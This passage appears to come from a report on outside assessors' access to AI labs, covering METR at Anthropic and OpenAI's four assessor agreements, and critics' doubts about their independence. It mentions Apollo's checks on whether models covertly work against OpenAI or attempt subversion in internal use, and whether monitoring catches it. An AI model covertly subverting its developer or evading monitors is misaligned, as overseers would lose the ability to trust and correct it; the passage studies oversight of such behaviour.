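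METR's staff are therefore well placed to study Anthropic's internal agents, including their tools and permissions. They are much less able to see what agents do for customers, whose files and credentials may differ greatly from those inside an AI company. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. In its November assessment, METR used its right to disclose which important evidence it could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are.

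OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which focus on models during training and internal use:

| Assessor | What it examines | View of deployed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Internal use, among other evidence |
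| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Mainly records of training and evaluations; a broader study of monitoring still depends on an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Indirect, through the tests |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | None described |

Apollo's work is the most relevant to affordances. It will assess four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and will see monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. Its team of six has four months. Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks, but OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a second in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

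Critics say this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Zvi notes that the assessors have no access to the company's Slack and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to and can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

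More access would not solve everything. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They judged these agents to have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones. An assessor at the company in the example could find out when the agent gained internet access and compare that date with the last test. But to learn what the agent has since done on thousands of customers' computers, the assessor would need records that the customers may not want to share, and a reliable way to read them.
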